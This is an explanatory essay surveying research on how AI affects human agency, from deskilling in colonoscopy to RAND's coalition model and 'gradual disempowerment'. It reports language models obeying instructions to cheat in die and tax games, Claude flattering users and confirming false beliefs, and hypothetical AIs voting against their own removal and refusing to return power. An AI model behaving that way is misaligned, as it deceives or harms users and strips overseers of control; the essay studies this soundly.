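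The order of a list can influence people even when they can see every option. In 2015 Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported five randomised experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants read about candidates on a mock search engine, where everyone could open the same pages but the order favoured one candidate or another. Biased rankings raised support for the favoured candidate by 20 per cent or more, and the researchers could disguise the bias so that participants showed no awareness of it. In most of the experiments, Americans judged candidates in an Australian election, so rankings probably matter less to people who already have firm views.

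Defaults also leave every option open. Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, discusses an employer who enrols staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. More people then end up in the plan, some because they never read the form. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends many such "nudges" and argues that they are inevitable, since someone has to present the choice somehow. Koralus replies that for many choices, different presentations lead to much the same result. Some known effects also fade with experience, as when traders become less prone to overvalue what they already own. He cites a 2022 analysis that found no evidence that nudges work after correcting for journals' preference for positive results.

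Even if nudges are weak, Koralus worries about how many decisions they could affect. A pension form frames one decision, while an AI assistant could frame most of the decisions in a person's day, so that her priorities come less and less from herself. He would prefer assistants that ask questions and help users inquire for themselves. The flat-hunter's assistant might ask whether she would accept a longer journey to work in return for a garden. She would still see only five flats, but her answer would help determine which five. Koralus argues for this design but doesn't test it, and it would take some of the time users hoped to save by using an assistant.

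### Skills that fade without practice

The best-known evidence that AI can make professionals worse at their work comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks possible growths on the screen.

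Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent after (145 of 648). This is a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

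Other measures in the same study changed less. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which was not statistically significant, and the number of advanced adenomas stayed nearly the same. Patients in the later period were also slightly younger, and more of them were men. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences probably remain. She also notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which can affect how much they find. The figure for the later period is based on an average of only 34 examinations per doctor.

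A clinic would have to weigh even a real loss of six points against what the AI adds. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 points. If both figures held for the same doctors, a clinic that used AI in a share s of its examinations would find more adenomas overall when

8.1s > 6.0(1 – s),

which means using it in more than about 43 per cent of them. But the doctors in those trials who worked without AI may already have become worse at it through exposure, a possibility that Budzyń and colleagues raise and that Zhou finds hard to support without examining each trial. If they had, AI would lift the Polish doctors from 22.4 to 30.5 per cent, only 2.1 points above where they started. The clinic would then have to use it in more than 74 per cent of examinations to come out ahead.

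A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
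|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more while the AI was on. Once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for which doctor did each examination, there was almost no difference between the first phase and the last, after the AI was turned off, so they found neither the lasting learning they had expected nor any deskilling. The unadjusted rate was higher in the last phase mainly because three of the seven doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in it, and most of the others had higher rates to begin with.

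The two results conflict less than they appear to. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31 per cent after adjustment, with an interval from 11 to 47 per cent. Among the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp fell by 7 per cent, with an interval from a 24 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise. A fall of between 11 and 24 per cent would fit both studies. The studies also used different AI systems and counted different growths, and neither randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI.

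Learners may be affected differently because they have no earlier skill to lose. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared the later work of six doctors who had trained with or without AI. Those who had trained with AI did better, but with only six doctors, a difference in talent could explain the result. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on another colonoscopy study, also interprets that study's results as lasting learning. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Deskilling in medicine is therefore a reasonable worry, but it rests on one result, and the best test so far that included a period after AI use did not find it.

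### The feeling of being in control

A person can keep her skill and still feel that she is no longer the one acting. Researchers measure this feeling by asking people how much control they felt, and also indirectly, using how people perceive time. Someone presses a key, hears a tone a quarter of a second later, and judges when each happened. Patrick Haggard and colleagues found in 2002 that people who pressed the key voluntarily judged the press and the tone to be closer together than they were. When magnetic stimulation of the brain made the finger move, the two seemed further apart. Psychologists call the shortening "intentional binding". If someone judges a gap of 250 milliseconds to be 200 when she picks the action and 240 when a computer picks it, her binding has dropped from 50 milliseconds to 10.

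Bruno Berberian and colleagues applied this measure to automation in 2012. People supervised a simulated aircraft while a computer did varying amounts of the work. As the computer took over more of the task, binding weakened and people said they felt less in control.

Critics of the measure argue that binding may reflect a belief that one event caused the other, regardless of who acted. A weaker feeling of control may also not be a bad thing. If the computer chose the manoeuvre, the pilot is right to feel less in control. The dermatologist may be in more danger of feeling more in control than she is, since she could sign off 120 places every week and feel that she had decided them all.

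Outside the laboratory, most of the evidence is self-reported. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people who published text that AI had written for them felt less ownership of it. It also cites a study in which young professionals said that working with ChatGPT made them feel less accomplished when it removed the challenge. Such feelings can matter to people even if the work is good, but they don't show that people have become less able to act, or that they feel less in control of what they still do themselves.

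### Letting a machine do the cheating

Acting through somebody else can make it easier to do wrong. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether delegating to a machine has the same effect. Participants each saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported, so reporting a six earned six cents whatever the die had shown. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a program do it, and the researchers varied how people instructed the program.

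| How participants reported | What they had to do to cheat | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Report a false number | 95% |
| By writing rules for a program | State which false number to report for a given roll | about 75% |
| By choosing examples to train a program | Pick a set of records with false reports in it | about 50% |
| By setting a goal for a program | Turn a dial from accuracy towards profit | about 15% |

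In a second study, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern. Köbis and colleagues think people cheat more when they can leave the method to the machine, because they don't have to spell out the lie.

The 15 per cent figure is hard to interpret because the dial had seven settings and the researchers counted only the one at the accuracy end as honest. Someone who set it at random would count as honest about 14 per cent of the time. The result held when the researchers changed the dial's labels, so misunderstood wording is unlikely to explain it, but a person who leaves a dial near the middle has not clearly decided to cheat. The first two rows give a clearer comparison, because to cheat, people who wrote rules had to state a false number just as explicitly as those who reported in person, and far more of them did.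 The stakes were tiny, though. The ten rolls added up to 35, so the most anyone could gain by lying was 25 cents.

Köbis and colleagues then had people write instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. In the die game, people did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked humans. In a second game, they had to declare earnings, and 35 per cent of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. On average, people told machines to declare slightly less of their income (82.9 per cent) than they told humans to declare (85.0 per cent).

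The human and machine agents differed much more in their behaviour. When told to cheat as much as possible, human agents obeyed roughly 25 to 40 per cent of the time, although refusing cost them money. The four language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) obeyed about 60 per cent of the time in the tax game and 95 per cent in the die game. So even if people ask for no more cheating than before, delegating to machines will lead to more of it, because a machine is less likely than a human assistant to refuse. These models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions worked best at stopping the tested models from cheating.

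Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that it made people more prosocial in a game where group members must together contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. The effect probably depends on the kind of decision, and may also depend on the form the instructions take. Someone who has to set a policy in advance may think harder about fairness than someone who only turns a dial towards profit.

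### Disempowerment in real conversations

Experiments like these use artificial tasks, but Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, has looked for loss of agency in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, using software that groups and summarises them so that researchers don't read them.

On one definition, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. For example, someone might be deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure her into thinking that economic needs come first. Or she might ask it to write her comment to the planners, then send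 the comment even though it doesn't express her view.

On this definition, a person can lose a skill without being disempowered. Few people would lose power over their lives by switching from navigating by the stars to using GPS. Deferring to someone is disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs or to choices that don't fit one's values.

A transcript seldom reveals what someone really values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A doctor also has the potential to disempower a patient, because she controls his treatment and much of what he knows about his illness. The most common severe form, potential distortion of beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent). Severe potential distortion of value judgements and of actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate and severe cases together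 made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent about health, and less than 1 per cent about software.

Sharma and colleagues also found signs that the harm had happened, to users' beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and to their actions in 0.018 per cent, or about 720 and 270 of the 1.5 million. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written and regretted it at once, saying things such as "it wasn't me". Most of those whose false beliefs Claude had confirmed kept them.

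The assistant rarely made things up in these conversations. It more often agreed too eagerly with what the user already thought or confidently judged someone it had never met, and users usually asked for this. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average. Approval fell below average only where users had acted on the advice or adopted its value judgements and shown signs of regret. A company that trains its assistant to please people in the moment can therefore unintentionally make this problem worse. Sharma and colleagues found that one of Anthropic's models for scoring answers neither rewarded such replies much nor penalised them.

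The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. The models changed over the year, but users may also have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

A company can study conversations that no outsider could collect, and this one published results unfavourable to its product. But Claude models rated the conversations. Sharma and colleagues checked them against people and found that more than 95 per cent of ratings were within one level of the human rating on a four-level scale, a standard that would count a "moderate" case marked "severe" as agreement. Even a low error rate matters because severe cases are so rare. If the software wrongly marked just four harmless conversations in 10,000 as severe, about half of the reported severe cases of distorted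 belief would be false alarms. The study could also have undercounted cases, since the first filter missed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

The study also counts conversations, not people. If severe cases of distorted belief were spread evenly, someone who had 300 conversations a year would have about a 20 per cent chance of at least one (1 – 0.99924³⁰⁰). If they were concentrated among a few people in crisis, most users would never have one and a few would have many. Sharma and colleagues could not follow individuals from one conversation to the next, so they can't tell which pattern is correct. They also could not compare Claude's users with similar people who took the same troubles to a friend, and a friend might also have told them that their partner was toxic.

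### Temporary effects and lasting loss

A loss of agency is lasting only if it remains after the person has stopped using AI and had time to practise. To detect such a loss, researchers would need to test people before they use AI, while they use it, just after they stop, and again some months later. Suppose a doctor finds adenomas in 30 of every 100 patients before she has AI, 38 with it, 24 in her first month without it, and 29 half a year later. Testing her only in the first month would suggest a serious loss, but nearly all of it was temporary.

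No study described above includes all four measurements. When the Polish doctors' detection rate fell, they were still using AI on other days, so nobody knows whether the rate would have recovered if they had stopped. The Norwegian trial included a period after AI use and found no significant drop. The experiments on rankings, control and cheating observed people for one task or session, and Anthropic's researchers looked at single conversations. There is good evidence that AI can change what people choose and do while they are using it, but very little evidence that it leaves them less able to choose.

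A temporary effect can still do permanent damage. A woman who ends a friendship because an assistant called her friend a narcissist may judge people well again the following week but still have lost the friend. Sharma and colleagues add that such choices can build on one another, gradually leaving a person in circumstances that don't reflect what she cares about. Her capacity to decide might be intact throughout, so checking only whether users keep their skills would miss part of the harm.

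### When delegation extends agency

Refusing AI's help can also reduce a person's agency. Koralus warns that people may lose autonomy if AI frames all their choices, but that they may also become ineffective if life grows too complicated to manage alone, especially when others are using AI. The less experienced Norwegian doctors could do a task better with AI than without it. An assistant that explains a tenancy agreement may let someone who can't follow it choose a flat, rather than sign whatever the landlord puts in front of her.

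People can also govern their own lives by delegating, perhaps most clearly when they plan for a time when they won't be able to decide. In advance care planning, a person says what treatment she would want if she became too ill to speak for herself, and she may name a proxy to speak for her. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) reports that human proxies misrepresent patients' wishes in about a third of cases. Six of the 15 people in the study, which took place in Singapore, also could not name anyone they would trust as a proxy.

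Sim and colleagues asked 15 people to train an AI agent, built on GPT-4o, to act as their proxy. Each person said whether they would want doctors to try to restart their heart at five stages of illness, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives in dispute. The participants agreed with the agent 86.7 per cent of the time.

That figure looks better than the record of human proxies, but the two aren't comparable. The participants could still speak for themselves, had just told the agent what they wanted, and could correct it. A real proxy has to apply old wishes to a situation that the patient may never have imagined. The training may also explain little of the agreement. Many people might want resuscitation in the two milder scenarios and not in the three worse ones, and a fixed rule based on that pattern would often match their choices without any information about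 them.

Some participants wanted the agent to be a tool that helped them think through their wishes, and others wanted a proxy whose decisions a person would have to approve. Sim and colleagues favour something in between, an advocate that learns a person's values over time and presents them in discussions about her care. This advocate would give a patient who can no longer speak some influence over a decision that others would otherwise make without her. It would also need a way to handle changes of mind, since a patient may want something at 80 that she rejected at 60, and an agent trained on her earlier answers could hold her to them.

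### What people want to hand over

Wheeler and colleagues asked 289 American adults who had used AI before what they would delegate to an AI agent. The researchers wrote 45 scenarios in nine areas of life, and each participant judged one from each area. People were more willing to delegate communication and travel, and less willing to delegate mental health, physical health and professional work. The paper opens with an imagined woman, Maya, who happily lets an agent answer her landlord and rebook a flight, but hesitates when it offers to write up her therapy journal, change the timing of her blood-pressure medicine and negotiate her pay.

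How much automation people in the survey wanted depended on more than the agent's capability. Those who trusted the agent more, had used AI for the task before or expected to save money wanted more automation, while those who thought it would make the activity less fulfilling wanted less. Concern about privacy made no difference once Wheeler and colleagues controlled for the other factors. In their own words, many respondents said that an agent could do much of the work as long as they stayed involved or made the final decision. An earlier survey of 844 tasks in 104 occupations, which Wheeler and colleagues cite, found that workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI. For nearly half of the tasks, they wanted more human involvement than experts thought necessary.

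Wheeler's respondents were judging imagined situations, with fewer than 60 people per scenario on average, and some people behave differently when they are in trouble. Respondents were reluctant to hand over emotional support, among other things, yet "therapist substitute" was the most common role for Claude among users who showed strong attachment to it. The two groups are different people, so this doesn't prove inconsistency. But someone may sincerely want to make a decision herself and still ask an assistant to make it when she is in trouble.

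Preferences may also change with use. People who had already used AI for a task were more willing to automate it. They may have found that it worked, they may have liked the idea before they tried it, or they may have stopped valuing the activity once they no longer did it. A single survey can't separate these explanations. If the last one is right, people's stated preferences would be a poor safeguard, because people would come to approve of whatever they had already given up.

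## How could many separate delegations weaken collective control?

Delegations that are each reasonable can together weaken collective control, which is people's ability to shape shared outcomes. A renter who lets an AI assistant shortlist flats may lose little, since she can search for herself next time. But if everyone in town uses the same assistant, a landlord it leaves out has almost no way to reach tenants, even though no tenant chose that result.

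Many separate delegations weaken collective control when each one harms people whom the delegating party has no reason to consider. Large numbers alone don't cause the problem. If 1,000 clinics let software set the length of appointments and nobody else is harmed, they save a lot of time.

Suppose 100 hospitals are each deciding whether to let software sort their referral letters, which would save a hospital £50,000 a year. Trainee dermatologists learn by sorting these letters, and all the hospitals recruit from the same pool of trainees. Each hospital that delegates therefore makes recruits less skilled, which costs every one of the 100 hospitals £1,000 a year. A hospital that delegates saves £50,000 and bears only £1,000 of the damage it causes, so it does better by delegating whatever the others do. But once all 100 have delegated, each loses £100,000 a year to save £50,000, so all are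 £50,000 a year worse off than if none had delegated.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a similar loss of shared knowledge. In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own circumstances. People who study a problem for their own benefit also add to the general knowledge. When an AI agent gives them good advice, they have less reason to study, so the general knowledge shrinks. According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off in this model, while very accurate AI leaves them worse off. The model is theoretical and has not yet been peer reviewed. If it is right, allowing delegation only to highly capable systems would not prevent the loss and might make it worse.

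Separate delegations can also remove the checks that made each of them safe. Suppose the skin clinic's software ranks a patient too low, and her family doctor, a nurse and a complaints office each have an 80 per cent chance of noticing. If they work independently, all three miss the error in 0.8 per cent of cases (0.2³). Each could reasonably hand the checking to a program that also catches 80 per cent of errors, because the other two checks would remain. But if all three use the same program and it misses the same errors each time, 20 per cent of errors will get through.

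### Counting who can decide

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, proposes a way to track such losses. The model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. In that theory, a coalition is decisive if its members get what they want whenever they agree, regardless of what everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

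Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them. They also describe three ways AI can reduce human agency. People may lose their places in decisions (disenfranchisement), AI systems may gain places (enfranchisement), or AI may determine which options reach the people who decide (agenda control).

Suppose a hospital committee of five decides by majority vote how to spend its equipment budget. Any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. If AI systems take two of the seats, one of the ten is all human, six include one AI and three include two. The table compares this committee with several others.

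| Committee | Minimal coalitions | Members in each | All human | One AI | Two AIs | Three AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three people, with two seats abolished | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four people and one AI | 10 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Three people and two AIs | 10 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Two people and three AIs | 10 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

Abolishing two seats reduces the size of a minimal coalition from three people to two. Giving seats to AI doesn't change the number or size of the coalitions, so its effect is visible only in their membership.

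The hospital might have a good reason for each appointment. Perhaps the retiring member was often absent and the AI had a better record of predicting which equipment doctors would use. But suppose the committee can remove an AI only by majority vote, and the AIs always vote against removal. With one AI on the committee, any three of the four people can remove it. With two, all three people have to agree. The third appointment looks no more important than the first, but after it the two remaining people can't remove any of the AIs.

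Counting seats may also understate the influence of AI, because copies of one program will usually vote alike. On a committee of three people and two copies that vote together, the copies lose only if all three people vote against them. If each person votes independently and is equally likely to vote either way, the copies win about 88 per cent of the time. A member of a committee of five such people is on the winning side about 69 per cent of the time.

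Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum number of people in decisive coalitions for high-stakes decisions. On the committee with two AIs, requiring one person would change nothing, because every coalition of three already includes at least one. Requiring two people would disqualify the three coalitions that contain both AIs and leave the other seven. The two copies would then need to persuade two people instead of one.

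In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Nobody outside it can affect the result, and nobody can win without all of its members. A human dictator would fit this definition, which does not mention AI. So would a jury that must be unanimous, for its own verdicts, since its only decisive coalition is the whole jury. Whether a shrinking number of coalitions is a warning therefore depends on who belongs to them.

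The words "for all choices" matter too. If AI controlled the equipment committee, the hospital's board could still abolish the committee. People would lose that remedy if AI also controlled the board, and they would lose recourse to the regulator if AI controlled that as well. An institution that delegates may be relying on another to correct its mistakes without knowing whether the other has also delegated.

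### Power over the shortlist

The third route, agenda control, does not require the AI to have a seat on the committee. Suppose five people decide how many of the clinic's 30 early appointments to reserve for patients in severe pain. The current number is 4, and the members' ideal numbers are 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20. An AI drafts one proposal, and each member votes for it if it is closer to her ideal than the current number is. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025) uses the same voting rule in its simplest model of an AI mediator that proposes compromises to groups.

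The AI can get a majority for any number from 5 to 19. If it proposes 5, only the member who wants 4 votes against it. If it proposes 19, the members who want 12, 16 and 20 vote for it, because each prefers 19 to 4. People cast every vote and all ten minimal coalitions are still human, so the counts are the same as for a committee without AI, even though the AI has chosen among 15 possible results.

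It would lose most of this power if members could amend the proposal. Someone could suggest 12 instead of 19, and the members who want 4, 8 and 12 would support the change. No other number could then win a majority against 12. Amending works here because anyone can think of the number 12, but the woman looking for a flat cannot ask about a listing she doesn't know exists. Boudreaux makes this point in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) and calls agenda control the most subtle of the three mechanisms. He suspects people would experience the loss as a convenience, because their decisions would seem to be getting easier.

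Researchers could include the AI in the counts by treating its agreement as necessary for anything to reach a vote. Each of the ten minimal coalitions would then consist of the AI and three people, so none would be all human. This correction is reasonable, but it gives the same result whether the AI drops one hopeless option or everything except its top-ranked option. It also requires someone to know that AI drew up the list. The hospital could learn more by having a person prepare the shortlist for one decision in ten without seeing the AI's version, and then comparing the two.

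### Influence that doesn't depend on votes

People also have influence because institutions need them. A hospital has to listen to its nurses partly because it cannot open without them. In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues used this idea to argue that people could lose control over society even if AI never suddenly seized power, a process they called "gradual disempowerment".

"Gradual Disempowerment" begins with the claim that economies, states and cultures now serve human preferences fairly well. People help to keep them that way by voting and by choosing what to buy. Institutions also have a reason to consider what people want because they depend on human work. Companies need employees, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This reason would weaken if AI could do the work. For example, a government that raised most of its revenue from automated companies could survive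 a general strike.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses in one area would then cause losses in others. For example, companies that no longer needed many workers could use their wealth to lobby for laws favouring more automation. AI-generated news and entertainment might make the change seem normal, so fewer voters would object. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become global and permanent, and could plausibly lead to human extinction or something similar, because people need substantial resources to flourish.

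If they are right, counting coalitions would miss much of the loss of collective control. An electorate could remain entirely human and keep the same majority rule while its government had less and less reason to fear strikes or keep citizens healthy enough to work.

The argument assumes that ordinary people have collective control to lose, which is open to question. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy issues in the United States between 1981 and 2002 and found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the citizens generally lost. If the same is true elsewhere, many people have never had much of the control that AI threatens. The threat still matters, because people with little influence may depend especially heavily on employers needing their work.

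*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kulveit's scenario and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, points out that such accounts also assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Progress could instead stall, or AI could become able to do some work much later than other work. If AI could replace a hospital's accountants but not its nurses, a nurses' strike would still close the wards. The final step in these accounts, from lost influence to extinction, seems the weakest. People might lose most of their influence and still live comfortably if the systems in charge continued to provide for them. Kulveit and colleagues have good reason to worry that nobody could then make the systems continue. That would leave people insecure, but it doesn't make disaster the likely outcome.

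### Rule by algorithm

Even if people keep their jobs and votes, they may stop understanding how institutions reach decisions. Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions, and so structure and limit what people can do, as markets do with prices and bureaucracies do with rules. A tax office could become an algocracy without computers seizing power, if software chose whom to audit and officials acted on its recommendations.

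His main example is an Amazon warehouse. People traditionally stored similar things together, so a worker who wanted a novel could walk to the books. Amazon's software puts each item wherever there is space, perhaps a novel beside a saucepan, and plots a route for the worker collecting an order. The warehouse wastes less and moves stock faster. The workers know what the system is for, but they can't find anything without it.

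Danaher thinks a government could similarly start making public decisions with software that is easy to follow, be impressed by the results, and gradually adopt more complicated systems. He argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them. Growing reliance on algorithms can therefore threaten legitimacy even as the decisions improve.

Danaher argues that a government that can force people to comply should let them examine the factors it relies on, and that a rough understanding, such as knowing that the tax software looks for likely evaders, is not enough. He sees three obstacles to examining these factors. Companies and governments have legal protection for some of their methods. Machine-learning systems generate their own rules, which even their programmers may be unable to explain. New programs usually build on others, so understanding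 one program may not explain the result.

Many separate delegations can make a decision hard to understand as a whole. Suppose a decision passes through ten programs, and an official has a 90 per cent chance of correctly understanding what each one did. If these chances are independent, she has only about a 35 per cent chance of understanding the whole decision (0.9¹⁰), even though each department could truthfully say that officials usually understood the program it had added.

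Danaher considers the objection that the programmers and managers hold the real power. *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* gives a reason to think citizens would struggle to hold them to account, since they are much less visible than the officials of a traditional bureaucracy. Danaher replies that the systems may become too complex for even their designers to understand, and that rule by a small group of experts would be objectionable anyway. The second reply is stronger because it applies even if someone fully understands the software.

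Danaher doesn't conclude that governments should remove the algorithms. Understaffed tax offices can use them to find evasion that officials would miss. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that automation can also protect minorities from officials' unconscious biases, although Danaher points out that designers may build the same biases into the software. Danaher thinks governments have to weigh these benefits against the loss of participation and understanding, and he is pessimistic about finding a way to get the benefits without the loss.

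### Would people let it happen?

Experts disagreed about this even before ChatGPT came out. In the summer of 2022, the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked them whether, by 2035, designers would build AI systems that let people easily control most of the technology-related decisions in their lives. Of the 540 respondents, who included developers, business leaders, researchers and activists, 56 per cent said no and 44 per cent said yes (Anderson and Rainie, 2023, *The Future of Human Agency*).

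Anderson and Rainie call the exercise nonscientific because the respondents were not a random sample, so the percentages describe only the people who replied. The answers are also more than four years old. The question was mainly about whether individuals would find systems easy to control, so a respondent could expect badly designed products without expecting society to lose control of its institutions. The respondents' reasons are more useful than the percentages.

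Many pessimists thought that the powerful companies and governments behind AI had little incentive to give people control, and that people would accept opaque systems for convenience. Many optimists expected regulation and new social norms to correct these problems, as they thought had happened with earlier technologies. They also expected companies to protect people's control because customers would demand it.

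The optimists are right that competition need not force everyone to delegate, since it does so only where delegation benefits those who delegate. A hospital whose booking program sometimes cancels urgent biopsies could lose money to a rival that kept its nurses. Even when delegation does pay, competitors can agree to limit it. If the 100 hospitals all agreed to keep having trainees sort letters, each would be £50,000 a year better off than if they all delegated. But any one hospital could gain by secretly breaking the agreement, so they would need a regulator or some other way to enforce it. Rival countries would find such an agreement harder to enforce, because no government has authority over all of them.

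Customer demand is a less reliable protection. People will probably complain about an assistant that spends their money without asking, but they can't complain about options they never learn about. They may also care more about price than control. J. Nathan Matias, who leads the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, told the canvassers that society would be asking which humans are in control, rather than whether humans are. By the RAND counts, a committee of five company executives is completely human, but the patients affected by its decisions may have no influence over it.

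Another objection to the RAND model is that few decisions have a fixed list of members. Researchers can count the seats on a committee, but no such list exists for the millions of choices that determine which flats people rent or which news they believe. Formal membership can also be misleading. The clinic's list needs the dermatologist's signature, so she belongs to every coalition that can approve it, and the counts would overstate what little real authority she has.

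Boudreaux also suggests tracking signs such as how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of decision one system handles. These would reveal the dermatologist's difficulty, but they can be ambiguous. If she changed 50 lines in every 1,000 last year and 10 this year, the software may have improved or she may have stopped reading. Planting known errors in the list would help distinguish these explanations. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making, but without results it is too early to know how well they work.

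The most hopeful objection is that people can take decisions back. American judges did so in 2024, when the Supreme Court ended their deference to agencies' interpretations of the law. They had never stopped interpreting other laws, so they still had the skills and institutions to do it. Taking decisions back would be harder in an Amazon warehouse. Amazon would have to move the stock back into a recognisable order before workers could find things by themselves again, and it would probably need more space.

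Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to reverse a much wider loss of control. AI systems in control would have to agree to return power, people might no longer have the necessary skills, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. The first reason applies only if AI has already gained control and would refuse to give it up. The other two could matter much sooner, even with software that follows instructions. The evidence that individuals lose skills is still limited, but a hospital can also lose a skill when the people who have it leave and it doesn't replace them.

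Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making. The skin clinic could do this by having its staff sort the letters without software for one week a year. If they needed three weeks to sort one week's letters, the clinic would know that it could not switch the software off at short notice, and could train more people before it needed to do so.

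## Are there decisions people should keep even if AI decides better?

If an AI system made better decisions than the people it replaced, and they could take the work back at any time, the system's limited ability would no longer be a reason to do so. They might still have reasons based on responsibility, dignity, legitimacy or the value of making a choice oneself. Three decisions are good tests of these reasons: how long an offender should spend in prison, which emergency patient a hospital should treat first, and which career a young woman should choose.

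### Who answers for the harm

Even an excellent system will sometimes harm somebody, and people will want someone to answer for it. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that this may be impossible with machines that learn, because their makers and operators cannot predict what they will do. He thought society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap. Berber (2023), in *Automated decision-making and the problem of evil*, sets out his argument in three steps:

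1. People are not responsible for actions they cannot control, or for the consequences.
2. No manufacturer, programmer or operator can control what an autonomous machine does.
3. So none of them is responsible for what it does.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He thought that if such a weapon committed a war crime, it would be unfair to blame its programmers or the commanding officer for something they couldn't control, and pointless to punish a machine that cannot suffer. He concluded that armies should not use such weapons. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends the argument to AI agents, because no user, developer or deployer fully controls what an agent does. For example, the man whose assistant removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list never approved this, and the developer presumably hadn't foreseen it.

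But responsibility doesn't usually require complete control. Careless animal owners, for example, are liable for harm their animals cause. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) argues similarly that in hospitals, the designer is responsible for the AI's design and performance, and the doctor is responsible for acting on its output. It adds that a truly unforeseeable harm leaves no more of a gap in responsibility than a patient's unforeseeable allergic reaction to a drug.

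People can also foresee how often a machine will fail without foreseeing when. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes a machine that does damage only if someone rolls the same number five times in a row, a chance of about 0.01 per cent. A clear warning might shift responsibility from the designer to the user. If the skin clinic's software had the same chance of a serious failure with each letter, the clinic would see one about every 83 weeks, so it couldn't claim to be surprised. But the warning doesn't help the patient, who never agreed to take the risk.

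Berber worries most that so many people contribute to a system that none of them feels responsible. The engineers did their best, the regulators approved something safer than the alternative, and the doctor trusted a system that others had approved. Karpova (2025), in *Algorithmic Authority and Moral Responsibility*, would give each of them a share of responsibility that matches their ability to foresee and prevent harm. This seems right in principle, but it won't satisfy a widow who wants to know whose fault it was.

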